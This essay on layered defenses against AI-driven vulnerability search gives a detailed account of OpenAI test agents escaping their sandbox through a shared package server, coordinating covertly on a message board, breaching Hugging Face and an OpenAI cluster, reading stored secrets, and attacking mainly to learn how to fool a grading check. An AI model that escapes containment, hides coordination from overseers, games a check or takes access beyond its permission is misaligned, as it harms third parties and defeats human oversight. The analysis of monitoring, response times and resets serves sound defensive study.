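Months of delay are useful only if defenders repair something in that time. In April 2026, over 99% of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues had found with Mythos Preview remained unpatched. The model had found thousands that it rated as serious. Anthropic paid professionals to check each serious report before sending it on, so that false alarms wouldn't overwhelm the volunteers who maintain free software. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they had checked. Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax the requirement for human review.

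The 99% figure makes repair look slower than it is, since Anthropic had been testing the model for only about a month. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic gives maintainers up to 135 days before publishing the details. A published fix protects only the people who install it. With a doubling time of four months, searchers can do about twice as much on the same budget by the end of the 135 days. With a doubling time of 0.7 months, they can do about 80 times as much, nearly enough to offset a 1% layer.

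Defenders can sometimes act before a fix is ready. If a website's owner learns of a serious unpatched flaw, limiting access to the site adds a temporary layer of defense within minutes and gives the developers time to write and test a patch. Until the patch is ready, ordinary visitors can't use the site normally.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a long search against a real stack happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym when its agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

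OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. The agents installed software from an internal server that kept copies of public packages. This server was the weak point, because every agent could reach it and it could reach the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so that it could measure what the models could do.

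| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes on the package server and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| June 26–27 | Took control of the package server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
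| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

In Schwartau's terms, the protection held for long enough. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and the first signs came more than six weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these early warnings. The responders in June traced the activity to the right test but judged that it didn't need to stop, so the two weeks were of no use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the July 5 response didn't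 know how significant the agents' message board was, although a team had seen it in May.

The response on July 19 was faster, but still too slow. Within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff began the shutdown almost three hours after that. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag something, and to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Pausing the agents within an hour would have kept them from reading those secrets, provided that the pause worked at once.

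OpenAI also says that the monitor it now runs on models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitoring in light of the incident, and an ordinary security tool had already given it two weeks' notice. The case supports a rule requiring someone to stop the test more than it supports adding another detector.

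Visibility was not the problem at Hugging Face either. The company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. The attack lasted between four and five days, so the agents took two or three actions a minute. If every action had been an attempt to get past three layers that each let through 1% of tries, a search that solved the layers one at a time would have taken about two hours, while one that had to pass all three at once would have taken eight or nine months. A response time of five and a half hours, like OpenAI's on July 19, would be far too slow to stop the first search but easily fast enough to stop the second.

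### What METR found

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

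The agents mostly had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as proof of success. Submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they wrongly believed that OpenAI applied it.

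The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined check worked, so that they could fool it. If Titotal's argument is right, an agent will give up on a loophole when a further constraint makes it take too much effort to exploit. These agents believed they faced such a further constraint, and they responded by searching more widely and doing more harm. They had no honest way to finish the task and nothing else to do with their time, and in that situation an extra constraint may only redirect the search.

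The message board also let agents build on each other's discoveries, such as a password or a way past a control. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. Others recruited agents with little budget left to run such experiments. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent would not have reached alone. Limiting each agent's budget therefore did little to limit the search as a whole.

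The attack ended partly by luck. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important organizers, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't yet know it was involved. Willison points out that it learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that the company had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack.

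The investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded how well the safeguards worked and how well the company investigated the incident. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, and they found mistakes in its work. They did not check the dates and response times, which come from OpenAI's own report.

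### Using the time to undo progress

OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent controls, because attackers must then get past all of them at once. The incident doesn't quite support that reasoning, because the agents got past one control at a time and kept what they had gained. Defenders can restore the controls' combined effect if they use the time after an alarm to take those gains away, for example by canceling stolen passwords and rebuilding machines.

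Suppose again that a searcher solves three 1% layers in turn, but that the defenders reset all its progress at regular intervals. With a reset after every 100 tries, the searcher gets through all three layers in about 8% of the intervals. That falls to 1.4% with a reset after every 50 tries, and to about 0.01% with one after every ten. Frequent resets can help the defenders more than another layer would, and they work even without an alarm.

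This calculation assumes that the searcher starts from nothing each time. If a company rebuilds a machine with the same flaw, an attacker who remembers the way in will be back almost at once. On July 6, however, OpenAI removed the shared password and blocked the route that the agents had used, and the rebuild erased their messages. The first attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed, but the agents found another way about 47 hours after the server came back. The rebuild took the staff two days and delayed the agents for about as long.

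Some of the agents' progress had survived outside the server. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, and it found that such unauthorized communication had become more serious during training. Erasing the notes did not remove the model's tendency to leave them. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left, and used it to make themselves administrators again. A reset has to cover everything the searcher can draw on, which is difficult when some of that is stored in a model's weights.

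### When defenders search first

The estimate above of months of delay assumes that only attackers get better at searching. Defenders can use the same models to find joint gaps and close them first. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview and fixed them all. No later attacker can use those flaws, however powerful its model, so fixing them gives defenders a more lasting benefit than delay does.

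Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. People first worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers have since become one of the main tools for securing free software. Carlini and colleagues still warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

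Stacking makes the defenders' search easier to complete. Suppose a system has N joint gaps, and the defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one before any attacker does. The probability that they find all N first is 0.99ᴺ, which is 13% for 200 gaps. If an extra layer reduces the number of gaps to 20, the probability rises to 82%, even if each remaining gap is no harder to find.

The calculation treats the gaps as separate contests, but attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same gaps in a similar order. This favors whoever starts first. A defender with a head start will already have closed the gaps that attackers would find most easily, so correlation between the two searches helps the defender, unlike correlation between layers, which weakens the stack.

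Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to 12 months. Schneier thought the lead was even smaller, because the UK AI Security Institute had judged GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, to be comparable at finding vulnerabilities. ExploitGym suggests a larger gap in writing exploits that work with the defenses on, where Mythos Preview succeeded about twice as often as GPT-5.5. Either way, the head start was shorter than the life of many devices that never receive updates.

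Schneier also thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it. An exploit has to work only once, while a fix has to leave everything else working and then reach every copy of the software. He expects a more dangerous period first and an advantage for defenders later, when AI helps write more secure software from the start. That advantage depends on replacing old systems, which AI can speed up only to some extent.

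Defenders can also face constraints that attackers don't. Hugging Face first sent the log of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. A layer meant to stop attackers therefore slowed the response to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advises others to have a suitable model ready before they need it.

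Written rules are harder to search in this way because no tool can confirm that a way of saving money is harmful. A tool can automatically confirm that a program has a memory flaw, and all 112 of the Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real. Schneier expects AI to find loopholes in tax law as readily as in software. Companies can patch software within days, but legislatures usually take years to close a loophole, and lobbyists may defend it.

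A company's rules for its own agent fall in between, since nobody has to vote on them. Before it starts the cloud-bill agent, the company could ask another model to list every saving that the three rules allow, and have someone who knows the systems read the list. The lapsed security license would probably be on it, and a fourth rule would take a minute to write. The company would have to repeat this with each stronger model, and the person reading the list would have to recognize the harm in items that look like ordinary savings.
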